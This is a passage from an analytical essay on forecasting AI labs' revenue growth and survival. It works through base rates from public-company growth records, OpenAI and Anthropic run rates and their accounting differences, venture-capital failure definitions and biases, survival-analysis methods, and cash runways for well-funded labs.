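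The move from 9.1 to 7.0 standard deviations also means little. Under a normal distribution, it makes OpenAI's projection almost 30 million times likelier, merely because the forecaster has dropped the steelmakers and supermarkets from the class. If the forecaster assumes no shape for the distribution, the mean and standard deviation show only that at most 1 ÷ (1 + *k*²) of cases can lie *k* or more standard deviations above the mean. That is 1.2 percent for 9.1 standard deviations and 2 percent for 7. These limits are too loose to be useful because a standard deviation reveals so little this far above the mean.

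### Estimating the rate of something that has never happened

A simpler method ignores the shape of the curve and counts the observations that reached 108 percent. None did, so the observed rate is zero, but zero is a poor starting belief because no evidence could ever raise it. The standard fix is the 3/N rule. If an outcome has a true rate *p*, the chance that *N* independent cases contain no example of it is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3 ÷ *N*. For six labs that all survived, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 39 percent on the closure rate, while 3 ÷ *N* gives 50 percent, so the approximation works only for large classes.

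With 18,897 observations, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.016 percent on the true rate, or about one in 6,300. Laplace smoothing instead estimates the rate as 1 ÷ (*N* + 2), or 0.005 percent. Mauboussin and Callahan mention both methods and say that each gives a likelihood below 0.1 percent.

However, the rule assumes independent cases, and the 18,897 windows overlap. A company's 1995–2000 and 1996–2001 windows, for example, share four of their five years. Each company in the class supplies more than eight windows on average. Setting *N* to the number of distinct companies, 2,229, raises the ceiling to 0.13 percent, or about one in 740, which is above the paper's 0.1 percent.

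Of the two counts, the number of companies, 2,229, seems the safer estimate of how many independent cases there are, though neither is exact. It may be too low, because a company that was in the range in the 1960s and again in the 1990s supplies more than one independent case. It could also be too high, because companies in the same period rise and fall together. About half of the 25 fastest cases date from the 1990s, when there was both a merger wave and a technology boom.

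Narrower classes raise the ceiling further. The rule gives 0.19 percent for the 1,610 information technology observations and 0.86 percent for the 350 software ones. If software companies also supply about eight and a half windows each, those 350 observations come from about 41 companies, and the ceiling is about 7 percent. The ceiling rises because the samples are smaller, which doesn't make OpenAI's projection more likely. Forty-one companies are too few to rule out something that happens to one company in twenty.

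No company has grown this fast, which limits the share of companies that could be expected to do so to at most 0.016 percent or at most 7 percent, depending on the reference class and on what counts as a case. Even the right limit would apply to a company drawn at random from the class, so a forecaster still has to decide how far evidence about OpenAI should raise it.

### What public companies leave out

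Widening a reference class can reveal companies that grew faster than any in the original class. A database of public companies misses firms that do most of their growing before they list. OpenAI was private in 2024, and Anthropic was private until November 2026, so neither would have appeared in such a database while it was growing fastest. The class is also limited to the United States, so it leaves out Chinese and European companies.

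The $2 billion floor also excludes fast growth by smaller companies. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* describes a search across industries and eras that found no company that had matched Anthropic's growth without acquisitions or government contracts. Among the nearest cases, Google's revenue grew from about $400 million to $6 billion between 2002 and 2005, or roughly 147 percent a year. That is faster than OpenAI's projection, but much of the growth came while Google was still too small for Mauboussin and Callahan's class. The software company Snowflake took ten years to reach $1 billion in revenue, and Standard Oil needed 34 years to dominate its industry. A forecaster estimating a neolab's revenue in its first years of selling would learn more from companies below the floor than from those above it.

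The last omission affects any five-year growth rate, because a company must report sales at both ends of the window to have one. Companies that close or are acquired before the window ends drop out of the class. Removing closures makes typical growth look better than it was. Removing acquired companies could bias the figures either way, since buyers take over both struggling firms and very successful ones. This probably matters little for OpenAI, which has a balance sheet of $130 billion according to a source cited in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. But the missing companies could be the most relevant ones for a neolab that might be sold within two years.

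### From $10 billion to $100 billion

In October 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress, compared OpenAI with a different reference class, US companies that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual sales. The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws* reports that he found seven in a fifty-year period that had done it within ten years. Tesla and Meta were the fastest at seven years, and Google took ten. OpenAI was projecting a rise from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion by 2028 or 2029.

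Revenue that rises tenfold in seven years grows 39 percent a year, and over ten years the rate is 26 percent. OpenAI would need to grow 97 percent a year to achieve a tenfold rise to $100 billion in 2028, or 67 percent a year to do so in 2029. Both rates are far outside the reference class, so Burnham's comparison and Mauboussin and Callahan's lead to the same conclusion.

Mauboussin and Callahan's class includes all the companies that started at a given size, whether they grew or shrank. Burnham's includes only those that reached $100 billion, so it can show the fastest that any company has grown to that size but not how often companies reach it. If seven companies succeeded, the base rate would be 7 percent if 100 companies had reached $10 billion, but 0.7 percent if 1,000 had. The Decoder does name some that stalled, such as the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy,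 which both passed $10 billion but never $40 billion.

In the February paper, Mauboussin and Callahan tested Oracle's projection that its cloud business would grow from $10 billion to $166 billion in five years. They compared it with companies that started with $8 billion to $12 billion in sales, a class with 4,385 observations and mean growth of 5.7 percent a year. At that rate, a company with $10 billion in sales would have about $13 billion five years later. Oracle's projection requires 75 percent a year, which no company that started with $5.6 billion or more has achieved. Mauboussin and Callahan note that this compares a division with whole companies. Oracle and OpenAI are also partners in Stargate, a venture to build data centers, so a forecaster should not count their two projections as independent tests of the base rate.

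### What the companies have earned since

Since Burnham wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic have outgrown everything in either class. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) added up the two companies' run rates. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. You and Bye combined the companies because part of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI, and a sum does not count customers who switched between the two as new revenue. The companies had once projected a combined $85 billion in revenue for 2027, which The Information described as optimistic. Their combined run rate passed that figure more than a year early.

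Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing give firmer figures because they report actual sales. Its revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025 and $33.242 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a research firm that covers private companies. Its 2025 revenue puts it in Mauboussin and Callahan's class of companies with $2 billion to $5 billion in sales. From there, growth of 108 percent a year for five years, which no company in the class managed in 75 years, would bring revenue to about $180 billion in 2030. But if Anthropic repeats its third-quarter sales in the fourth quarter, it will end 2026 with about $50 billion and would then need growth of only 38 percent a year for four years to reach the same total. That is now quite plausible. Tesla and Meta grew about that fast for seven years, though they started from much less than $50 billion.

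That does not show that the base rate was wrong. Even if the true rate were one in 740, a company would sometimes do it, and people are looking at Anthropic now because it grew. But two labs in the same industry have both come far closer than the class suggested, which is hard to attribute to luck. Companies like these more likely belong in a class with a higher rate, and the record up to 2024 had too few cases to reveal it.

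#### Two ways of counting a sale

The run rates are hard to compare, mainly because Anthropic and OpenAI record sales through partners differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's share as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, and the choice depends on who controls the relationship with the customer.

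In September 2026 Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI had a run rate of $70 billion. This was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method so that investors could compare the two companies. By OpenAI's own method the run rate was $50 billion. Anthropic's run rate was about $65 billion at the end of July and, by Sacra's estimate, $80 billion at the end of October. In September the two companies may therefore have been roughly level by Anthropic's method, but Anthropic was clearly ahead when each company used its own. You and Bye note this difference in method, and their $105 billion total adds two figures that do not measure quite the same thing.

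A fast-growing company's run rate also exceeds its sales for the past year, because the run rate is based on the latest month, when sales are highest. Anthropic had a run rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to company announcements recorded by Willison (2026), but sold only about half that much during the year. Mauboussin and Callahan's growth rates come from full-year sales, so a forecast that starts with a run rate and ends with a year's sales will understate the growth the company needs.

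Companies also differ in how they calculate the run rate. The usual method multiplies the latest month's revenue by 12. OpenAI starts with revenue from active subscriptions and adds a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it makes the calculation. Customers can also easily cut their usage. Usage brought in 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, much of it without long-term commitments, according to the company's filing as reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

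#### The flat autumn

In their August newsletter, You and Bye suggested that growth might already be slowing during 2026. The combined run rate almost doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. They cautioned that the dates and figures behind these estimates are uncertain.

Later figures support them. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent from the first quarter to the second and 47 percent from the second to the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At 47 percent a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. OpenAI's slowdown was much sharper. Forlini, citing a Wall Street Journal report that relied on anonymous sources, writes that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent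 below its internal expectations. The sources partly blamed the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly and that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter.

An earlier estimate by Epoch AI helps show how unusual the plateau is. Epoch fitted two models to OpenAI's reported revenue, one with a single growth rate and one whose rate could change once. It chose the two-rate model using the Bayesian information criterion, which is related to Akaike's formula but usually penalizes each extra parameter more. OpenAI's run rate had grown 13.8-fold a year for most of 2023 and 3.2-fold a year from the end of 2023 to August 2025, when it reached $13 billion. At 3.2-fold a year, it would have reached about $42 billion in August 2026, and the actual figure was a little over $40 billion. By the end of November, the same trend would have reached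 about $61 billion, or between $56 billion and $66 billion within Epoch's margin of error. If a run rate of $50 billion was 20 percent below expectations, OpenAI had expected about $62 billion, so its internal target seems to have been close to a continuation of its old trend.

Extrapolating OpenAI's recent growth used to predict its next year's revenue much better than the record of other companies did, but this suddenly stopped being true. Epoch AI had called such extrapolation aggressive because growth rates this high often fall as companies get bigger.

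### What OpenAI's projection still needs

The 108 percent in Mauboussin and Callahan's test was the growth OpenAI needed from 2024. OpenAI has since grown faster, so it can now grow more slowly and still reach the target. A calendar year's sales roughly equal its mid-year run rate, so the calculation below treats 2029 sales as the run rate for July 2029, 31 months after the end of November 2026.

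| Starting point | OpenAI's sales at that point | Growth needed for $145 billion in 2029 | Growth needed for $184 billion in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | 108% a year | 118% a year |
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | 82% a year | 94% a year |
| End of November 2026 | run rate of about $50 billion | 51% a year | 66% a year |

Reaching the revised 2030 projection of $284 billion from the $50 billion run rate would take growth of about 62 percent a year. All these growth rates assume that OpenAI made its projections with its own accounting method, which does not count partner sales in full. A forecaster who started from the $70 billion figure, which does count them in full, would underestimate the growth needed to reach the original 2029 target, putting it at only 33 percent a year.

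Growth of 51 percent a year for two and a half years is still faster than any case in Burnham's class, where the record was 39 percent. But Tesla and Meta kept up their pace for seven years, and a high rate is much easier to sustain for two and a half. Neither paper has a base rate for windows this short or companies this large. The spread of growth rates narrows as companies get bigger, from 10.6 points for those that start with $2–5 billion to 9.6 for those that start with $8–12 billion, so a class of $50 billion companies would probably contain very few cases above 50 percent.

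The longer OpenAI's revenue stays flat, the faster it will have to grow afterward to reach the original target. If its run rate stays at $50 billion for another six months, it will need to grow 67 percent a year from then on, and if it stays there for a full year, 96 percent. If the run rate were still flat at the end of 2027, OpenAI would again need almost the rate that no company in the reference class has achieved, though for a shorter time.

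### Using the two leaders as a class

A forecaster might be tempted to use OpenAI and Anthropic alone as the reference class for a neolab's revenue, because both are AI labs that began with very little revenue and have detailed records. Epoch AI found that Anthropic had grown tenfold a year and OpenAI 3.4-fold since each reached a run rate of $1 billion. A neolab that reached $1 billion and then grew at OpenAI's slower rate would have a run rate of almost $40 billion three years later.

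These two companies are on the list because they succeeded. According to You and Bye, every other dedicated model developer, including Mistral, the Chinese labs, and xAI before SpaceX bought it, had a run rate below $1 billion as of late 2025 or 2026. A class that included them all would be very lopsided. For example, if two of ten developers had run rates of $65 billion and $40 billion and the other eight had an invented $500 million each, the average would be almost $11 billion. That is more than twenty times what a typical member earns and far less than either leader does. A single growth rate for that class would not describe any company in it, so a forecaster needs the whole distribution and a rough estimate of how likely a neolab is to join the top two.

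## What venture-capital records count as success and failure

A forecast of a lab's 2030 revenue assumes that the lab will still be in business. Published failure rates for venture-backed startups range from 22 percent of companies to 84 percent of founders, even though commercial databases cover tens of thousands of startups. Much of that gap comes from differences in what researchers count as failure, and some comes from companies missing from the databases.

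### Four decisions behind a survival rate

To calculate a survival rate, a researcher has to decide which companies to include, when to start tracking each one, which events end the tracking, and how to treat companies that are still running. *Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025) covers most venture-backed startups in the United States, using data on 95,968 companies founded between 1987 and 2021, mainly from the commercial database PitchBook. The paper studies how a tax on unrealised gains would affect founders, which requires an estimate of how often founders end up with nothing. The data follow each company from founding until it lists on a stock exchange, merges with or is acquired by another company, or shuts down.

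| Outcome | Companies | Share of all companies | Share of finished cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market listing | 2,046 | 2% | 4% |
| Merger or acquisition | 17,536 | 18% | 37% |
| Shutdown | 28,376 | 30% | 59% |
| Still running | 48,010 | 50% | – |

The failure rate is 30 percent of all the companies, or 59 percent of those that have reached a final outcome. Neither figure is the chance that a new startup will fail. Dividing by all the companies counts every one still running as a permanent success. Dividing only by those with final outcomes gives extra weight to outcomes that come early, and shutdowns came a little earlier (6.8 years after founding, on average) than acquisitions (7.7 years).

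Survival rates also depend on whether survival is measured from founding or from first funding. A startup normally enters a venture database only after an investor has funded it. If survival is measured from founding, a company that spent four years living on its founders' savings is credited with four years of guaranteed survival, because a similar company that failed in its third year would not be in the data. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, avoided this by selecting companies when they were first funded. They followed the 12,285 US startups that raised their first early-stage round between 1985 and 2004 to the end of 2010.

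Venture databases also can't show how the same companies would have done without venture capital. Kaplan and Lerner (2017), in *Venture Capital Data*, estimate that only about one in 500 new American firms with employees receives any. Puri and Zarutskie (2012), in *On the Life Cycle Dynamics of Venture-Capital- and Non-Venture-Capital-Financed Firms*, used 25 years of Census records, which cover employers with and without venture funding, to match venture-backed firms with similar firms that had none. The venture-backed firms had lower cumulative failure rates, mostly because fewer of them failed in the first years after the investment. A company is unlikely to run out of money just after raising a large sum, so early survival may reflect the cash more than the business. This is likely to be even more true of a neolab with a billion dollars.

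### What counts as a failure

In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's sample, 27 percent of startups went bankrupt. Many others were private companies that had raised no money for more than five years. Investors call such companies the "living dead", and most have probably stopped operating without announcing it. Counting them as failures raises the failure rate to 55 percent.

Hall and Woodward (2010) had the same difficulty in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, an earlier study of founders' payoffs. Their 15,212 finished cases include 3,352 confirmed shutdowns and another 4,220 that they inferred. The failure rate is 22 percent if only confirmed shutdowns count and 50 percent if the inferred ones count too.

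A company can also survive and still lose its investors' money. Azevedo and colleagues cite a study of the European Investment Fund's portfolio, which contained 709 complete write-offs, 829 sales at a loss and 527 sales at a profit. About a third of these investments failed if failure means a complete write-off, and about three quarters if it also includes sales at a loss.

| Data | Narrow definition of failure | Rate | Broad definition of failure | Rate |
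|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and Woodward | Confirmed shutdown | 22% | Confirmed or inferred shutdown | 50% |
| Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf | Bankruptcy | 27% | Bankruptcy, or more than five years without funding | 55% |
| European Investment Fund | Complete write-off | 34% | Write-off or sale at a loss | 74% |
| Azevedo and colleagues | Company shut down | 59% | Founder received nothing | 84% |

Each row uses a single dataset, so nothing but the definition changes from left to right. The difference is never less than 25 points.

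The 84 percent in the last row counts founders rather than companies. Venture contracts usually entitle investors to get their money back before founders receive anything, so a company can sell for tens of millions of dollars and leave its founders with nothing. Azevedo and colleagues estimate a 74 percent chance that a company's founders as a group receive nothing, through a shutdown or a poor sale. When the group does receive something, they estimate a 38 percent chance that a particular founder had already left with no shares. The 38 percent is probably too high, because it comes from the filings of companies that went public, and some founders missing from those filings had sold their shares at a profit. Most of Facebook's founders, for example, left before it went public and still became rich.

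Hall and Woodward compared founding a venture-backed company with taking a salaried job that paid about $367,000 a year after tax. They valued founding the company at $5.1 million more than the job for someone indifferent to risk, but at $600,000 less for a fairly cautious person, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2. The average payoff was high because a few founders made fortunes.

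Investors' returns are just as lopsided. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examined US startups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55 percent ended at a loss to investors, while the 6 percent that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all the money returned. The venture firm Sequoia put $12.5 million into Google in 1999 and had made more than $4 billion from it by 2005. An investor who had also put $12.5 million into each of 19 other startups and lost all of it would still have made 16 times their money overall. A class of startups can therefore be a good investment despite a high failure rate, so a forecaster can't infer a low chance of failure from investors' willingness to fund them.

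Kerr and colleagues also examined a successful venture firm whose partners scored each startup when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1. The partners had already turned down the startups they liked least, which would weaken any correlation, but their scores barely distinguished the future winners from the other startups they funded.

The 55 percent figure depends on guesses about prices. Many acquisitions had no reported price. Kerr and colleagues believed that most of these were fire sales, but they cautiously valued them at 1.5 times the money invested. If they were right about the fire sales, more than 55 percent of startups lost money for their investors. They valued companies that had raised no money for three years at a quarter of the amount invested. They report that their results hold for a wide range of other values.

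### Failures that the databases miss

Startups announce funding rounds but seldom announce that they have shut down. Kaplan and Lerner review a comparison of the two oldest commercial databases, VentureXpert and VentureSource, with the investments of 40 venture funds. VentureXpert listed fewer than 10 percent of the investments as defunct, although the true share was above 20 percent. VentureSource also listed too few as defunct, but its records of outcomes were more accurate.

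VentureXpert included nearly all the companies but listed many closed ones as active. A researcher can partly correct this by assuming that a company has closed after some years without funding, as Hall and Woodward did, and later Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf. That assumption can't correct VentureSource, which omitted some companies altogether, most of which had failed. If 300 of 1,000 startups fail and a database omits half of the failures, it will show 150 failures among 850 companies, or 18 percent instead of 30.

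Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used VentureSource, partly because an earlier comparison had found it less likely to omit deals. The evidence that it omits failures came from the records of only two funds, so it doesn't show how many are missing. But omitting failures would lower both their 27 percent and 55 percent figures.

VentureSource and VentureXpert often have different records for the same company. For 173 companies that appeared in both databases, VentureSource recorded 592 funding rounds and VentureXpert recorded 857. Only 13 rounds matched on date, amount, number of investors and valuation, though more than half the rounds in each database had no valuation to compare. Both also index a company only by its latest name, so a researcher who starts from an old list of startups may lose track of those that have changed names.

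### Successes that enter late

A database can also have backfill bias, which arises when it adds a company after the company has become well known and then fills in its earlier history. Kaplan and Lerner describe this bias in records of venture funds, where a firm's first fund may appear only if the firm raises a second. Similarly, Azevedo and colleagues warn that successful startups are overrepresented in PitchBook, which gathers its records from public filings, interviews and news reports. They filled gaps from three other databases, but those collect much of their information in similar ways.

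A venture-capital database can overstate the success rate if its staff add companies after they succeed. Suppose 30 of 100 startups succeed, and the database records 40 of the 100 when they first raise money, including 12 that later succeed. If its staff then add the other 18 successes as each one makes the news, the database will show 30 successes among 58 companies. Its success rate will have risen from 30 to 52 percent, although every entry is correct. A forecaster can avoid this by using a copy of the database saved at the start of the period being studied, if one exists.

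Backfill is a bigger problem for any reference class of "AI startups founded by researchers" that includes years when few people tracked such companies than it is for neolabs. A neolab's billion-dollar first round makes the news immediately.

### Companies still running

Half of the companies in Azevedo and colleagues' data have censored outcomes, meaning that too little time has passed to know how they will end. The failure rate would be 80 percent if all of these companies shut down and 30 percent if none did.

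The usual remedy, the Kaplan–Meier method, includes each company for as long as it has been tracked. In the invented example below, 100 startups raised money at different times. Thirty raised it only one year ago and are still running, as are 24 that raised it two years ago and 18 that raised it three years ago.

| Year after funding | Companies observed | Closed during the year | Chance of closing that year | Share still open at year's end | Too recent to follow further |
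|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90% | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 12 | 20% | 72% | 24 |
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 25% | 54% | 18 |

Of the 100 startups, 28 have closed, but 28 percent probably understates the failure rate because many of the others have not yet reached their second and third years, when closure is more likely. Multiplying the yearly chances of staying open (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75) gives 54 percent, so the estimated chance of closing within three years is 46 percent. This estimate assumes that recently funded companies will close at the same rates as older ones did, and the third-year figure comes from only 24 companies.

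An acquired company can no longer close, but a forecaster who drops it from the table on the day of the sale treats it as though it still could. Extended far enough into the future, that calculation would predict that every startup closes. It is better to count acquisitions as a separate outcome that competes with closure. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that 6.4 percent of their companies reach some kind of end each year. If 59 percent of those endings are shutdowns every year, about 16 percent of startups shut down within five years of founding and about 28 percent within ten.

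Censoring also affects good and bad outcomes unequally. An acquisition usually makes the news within days, while a quiet closure enters these datasets only after five years without funding. The most recent companies therefore look more successful than they will turn out to be. The five-year rule can also count a working company as closed. If Safe Superintelligence operated for more than five years on the money it raised in July 2026 and raised no more, a researcher applying the rule would record it as a shutdown.

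### Closures by funding stage

The most recent figures on closures come from companies that sell services to startups. SimpleClosure's *State of Startup Shutdowns 2025* (2025) analyzes several hundred startups that the firm helped shut down. Companies at Series A, usually the first large round after seed funding, made up about 6 percent of these shutdowns in 2024 and about 14 percent in 2025.

SimpleClosure's figure is the Series A share of all closures in its sample, which can rise without any change in the risk that a Series A company faces. For example, sixty Series A closures are 6 percent of 1,000 closures but 14 percent of 430. To calculate a failure rate, a forecaster would need to know how many Series A companies were operating at the start of the year. The sample also includes only startups that hired SimpleClosure, so it leaves out companies that simply stopped operating or had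 lawyers handle the closure.

*The H1 2026 Shutdown Report* (2026) from SimpleClosure shows that the firm handled more dissolutions in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier but the fewest AI closures in its history. SimpleClosure attributes the increase to older software companies that were running out of money. Carta, which manages share records for startups, reported in *State of Private Markets* (2026) that more than 60 percent of the venture money its customers raised in the first quarter went to AI companies. Startups that have just raised money rarely close, so forecasters should expect few AI closures in 2026 even if most of these companies eventually fail.

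Carta's data also has a selection problem. Its studies use customer records, and *State of Pre-Seed 2025 in review* (2026) excludes customers whose contracts forbid such use. Some neolabs are secretive enough that they might well ask for that contract term.

### Boom years

Startups that raise their first round in busy periods fail more often. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf ranked the quarters from 1985 to 2004 by how many startups received a first round. Startups funded in a quarter at the 75th percentile had a 35 percent chance of going bankrupt, compared with 20 percent at the 25th percentile. The pattern held after they removed the peak of the internet bubble.

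Among startups that eventually went public, those funded in the busy quarter were also worth $54 million more on average at their listing than those funded in the quiet one. If investors had merely become careless, their successes should have been smaller too. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors back riskier and more original companies when money is plentiful.

To test whether the money itself caused the effect, the researchers used the sums that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds buy established companies, but pension funds and endowments often give money to buyout and venture funds at the same time, so venture funds can receive more money for reasons unrelated to the quality of new startups. The effect of busy quarters was larger when the researchers counted only this kind of increase.

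It is not clear whether the current period counts as busy. Walker (2026), in *More money, fewer startups*, reports that the capital in early rounds on Carta rose 57 percent from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, while the number of rounds rose only 2 percent. By Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's measure, which counts startups, that is barely a boom. But their explanation depends on abundant funding, and money for AI is plentiful. A forecaster who applies a base rate from an average year to a neolab funded in 2026 therefore probably understates both its chance of failure and the size of a possible success.

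### How AI deals break the categories

In June 2023 the AI startup Inflection raised $1.3 billion. Nine months later Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, together with most of its staff, and paid to license its models. Reuters, citing an unnamed source, put the payment at about $650 million and reported that investors would make a modest return. Inflection continued under a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses. Britain's competition regulator later decided that the deal counted as a merger and cleared it.

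Inflection did not go bankrupt, so it is not a failure by the narrowest definition. Under a five-year rule, it will count as a failure in mid-2028 if it raises no more money. A researcher using Kerr and colleagues' three-year rule would already have valued it at a quarter of what investors put in, although Reuters reported that investors had recovered all their money two years earlier. That report is hard to check. The payment was half the size of Inflection's last round, so investors as a group could have profited only if Inflection had other cash to return.

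A database would record SpaceX's takeover of xAI in February 2026 as an acquisition. The two companies exchanged shares on terms that valued xAI at about $250 billion, but Elon Musk controlled both, so no independent buyer tested that price. The valuation also included the social network X, which dates from 2006 and had merged with xAI in 2025. The lab kept developing its Grok models inside SpaceX.

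The right code for each company depends on the forecaster's question.

| Question | Inflection | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Is it still a separate company? | Survival | Exit |
| Did investors get their money back? | Exit, near break-even if Reuters' source was right | Exit, at a large gain on paper |
| Is the lab still building its own leading models? | Failure, from March 2024 | Survival, under a new owner |

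For forecasting a neolab's survival, the most useful question is whether its research will continue, since that is usually what people want to know when they ask whether Safe Superintelligence will survive. By that test, Inflection failed and xAI survived, the reverse of what a list of separately operating companies would suggest.

SpaceX's money has supported xAI since February 2026, so the lab's survival since then is poor evidence of how long an independent lab can last. Instead of counting xAI as a survivor, a forecaster could count its survival only up to the merger and treat it as censored from then on. But the Kaplan–Meier method assumes that companies leaving the data face the same risks as those that remain. If labs tend to look for a buyer when they are running out of money, censoring them at that point will make independent labs seem safer than they are.

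Recoding two companies in a class as large as Azevedo and colleagues' would not visibly change the failure rate, but it could noticeably change the total value of exits. Their 15,870 exits with a known price average $258 million and total about $4.1 trillion. Adding xAI at $250 billion would raise that total by 6 percent.

In a small class of AI labs, the failure rate also depends on how outcomes are coded. Suppose that of ten labs, five are still independent, two have made licence-and-hire deals like Inflection's, one has joined a larger company as xAI did, and two have closed. The failure rate is 20 percent if only closures count as failures, 40 percent if the licence-and-hire deals count too, and 50 percent if every loss of independence counts. That 30-point range is about twice the standard error for a class of ten.

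## Estimating whether a well-funded lab will survive

Most companies in the venture databases raised far less than a neolab, so a forecaster will want a narrower class. The forecaster can narrow it by the size of the early rounds, the founder's record, the industry or the valuation. Studies exist for all four, but few measure survival. Many count stock market listings or large funding rounds instead.

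### Large sums before revenue

Quibi and Magic Leap both raised more than $1 billion before they sold anything. Quibi, a service for short videos on phones, raised $1.75 billion before its launch in April 2020 and announced six months later that it was closing. Magic Leap, which makes augmented-reality headsets, raised more than $2 billion before it sold its first one in 2018. It cut about half its staff in 2020 but stayed in business, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund later took control.

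Lists of such companies usually leave out the successes, because journalists compile them by looking back at money that investors lost. OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, a year before it first sold access to a model, but a list that includes Quibi would leave it out. Burnham's class of companies that reached $100 billion in sales had the opposite fault, since it left out those that fell short.

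A fairer method is to choose the companies before looking at their outcomes. The forecaster picks a past date, lists every company that had by then raised, say, $500 million without a sale, and finds out what happened to each one. The list would also include drug developers. BioWorld's *Newco news* compares the launch of Xaira Therapeutics, which started in 2024 with more than $1 billion, with a $1.1 billion raise by Roivant Sciences in 2017. Roivant went public in 2021, but Xaira is too young to have an outcome.

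Even a complete list of well-funded labs would be short. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes the $1 billion Series A of Flapping Airplanes, a research lab with no product. According to the research firm Dealroom, that round was in the top 1 percent of 3,497 comparable rounds, so at most about 35 were as large. New labs whose fates are unknown also keep joining the list. FutureSearch's six labs include neither Flapping Airplanes nor Prometheus, a company building AI for physical industries, which has raised more than $18 billion.

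Evidence on smaller rounds suggests that startups that raise unusually large ones fail more often. *The State of Consumer AI* (Bellomo and Waldock, 2026) compares failures by funding stage, using data from PitchBook, the authors' employer.

| Stage | Companies that failed | Share of money that went to failures | Average failed round | Average successful round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 16.1% | 34.8% | $11.7 million | $4.2 million |
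| Series B | 2.9% | 5.4% | $41.4 million | $21.9 million |
| Series D and later | 1% | 0.4% | $125.8 million | $327.0 million |

The seed figures are consistent. If 16.1 percent of companies fail and their rounds are on average 2.8 times as large as those of successful companies, the failures will account for about 35 percent of the money. But the median seed round was almost the same for failed companies ($3.9 million) as for successful ones ($3.7 million). The difference in the averages therefore comes from a minority of very large rounds raised by companies that failed.

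Bellomo and Waldock describe those companies as overfunded. Another possibility is that founders with riskier plans ask for more money, in which case the money did no harm. A forecaster can use the pattern without knowing which explanation is right, as long as neolabs resemble the companies with the largest seed rounds.

It is doubtful that failure rates by funding stage apply to a neolab, because its first round is called a seed round but is the size of a late-stage round. Treating it as a seed-stage company gives a failure rate of 16 percent or more, and treating it as a late-stage company gives 1 percent. A neolab lacks the customers that Series D companies usually have, but it has enough cash to pay its staff for decades, which seed-stage companies usually don't. Both rates are also too low, because many of the companies have not had time to fail. More than 40 percent of the money that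 consumer AI companies raised from 2015 to 2025 arrived in the last two years of that period.

### How long the money lasts

A forecaster can also do without a reference class and calculate a lab's runway, which is its cash divided by the amount it spends each month beyond its revenue. Reflection AI is the easiest neolab to do this for because the price of its computing lease, $150 million a month, is public. The lease runs from July 2026 through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). The rent totals $6.3 billion over that term (OODA Loop, *SpaceX signs computing power deal with open-source AI startup Reflection*), which is $1.7 billion more than the roughly $4.6 billion the lab has raised.

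The table shows how the runway changes with the assumptions if the lab has no revenue and raises no new funding. The staff cost is a guess of $1 million a year for each of about 230 employees.

| Assumption | Cash on July 1, 2026 | Monthly spending | Cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease only, nothing spent earlier | $4.6 billion | $150 million | January 2029 |
| Lease and staff, nothing spent earlier | $4.6 billion | $169 million | October 2028 |
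| Lease and staff, a quarter spent earlier | $3.45 billion | $169 million | March 2028 |

Even the amount Reflection has raised so far is uncertain. FutureSearch expects the lab's total funding to reach $7.6 billion by the end of 2028, but its range starts at $3 billion, less than the $4.6 billion it says the lab has already raised. Its forecasters may not have been sure all the money had arrived.

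Reflection will probably not keep spending at this rate until its cash is gone. After the first three months it can end the lease on 90 days' notice, so it is committed to only about $450 million of rent at any time. If it gave notice with $1 billion left, it could still pay its present staff for about two years after the lease ended, though they would have hardly any computers. The runway is therefore a better estimate of when the lab must find money or change its plans than of when it will close.

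SpaceX can give notice too, which could leave Reflection with plenty of cash but no computing to train its models. Granda, Rolfes and Wilkins (2026), in *Global Unicorn Tracker*, PitchBook's report on private companies worth at least $1 billion, treat this as a general weakness of AI developers. They gave seven large companies that build their own models an average score of 3.7 out of 10 for control over their computing.

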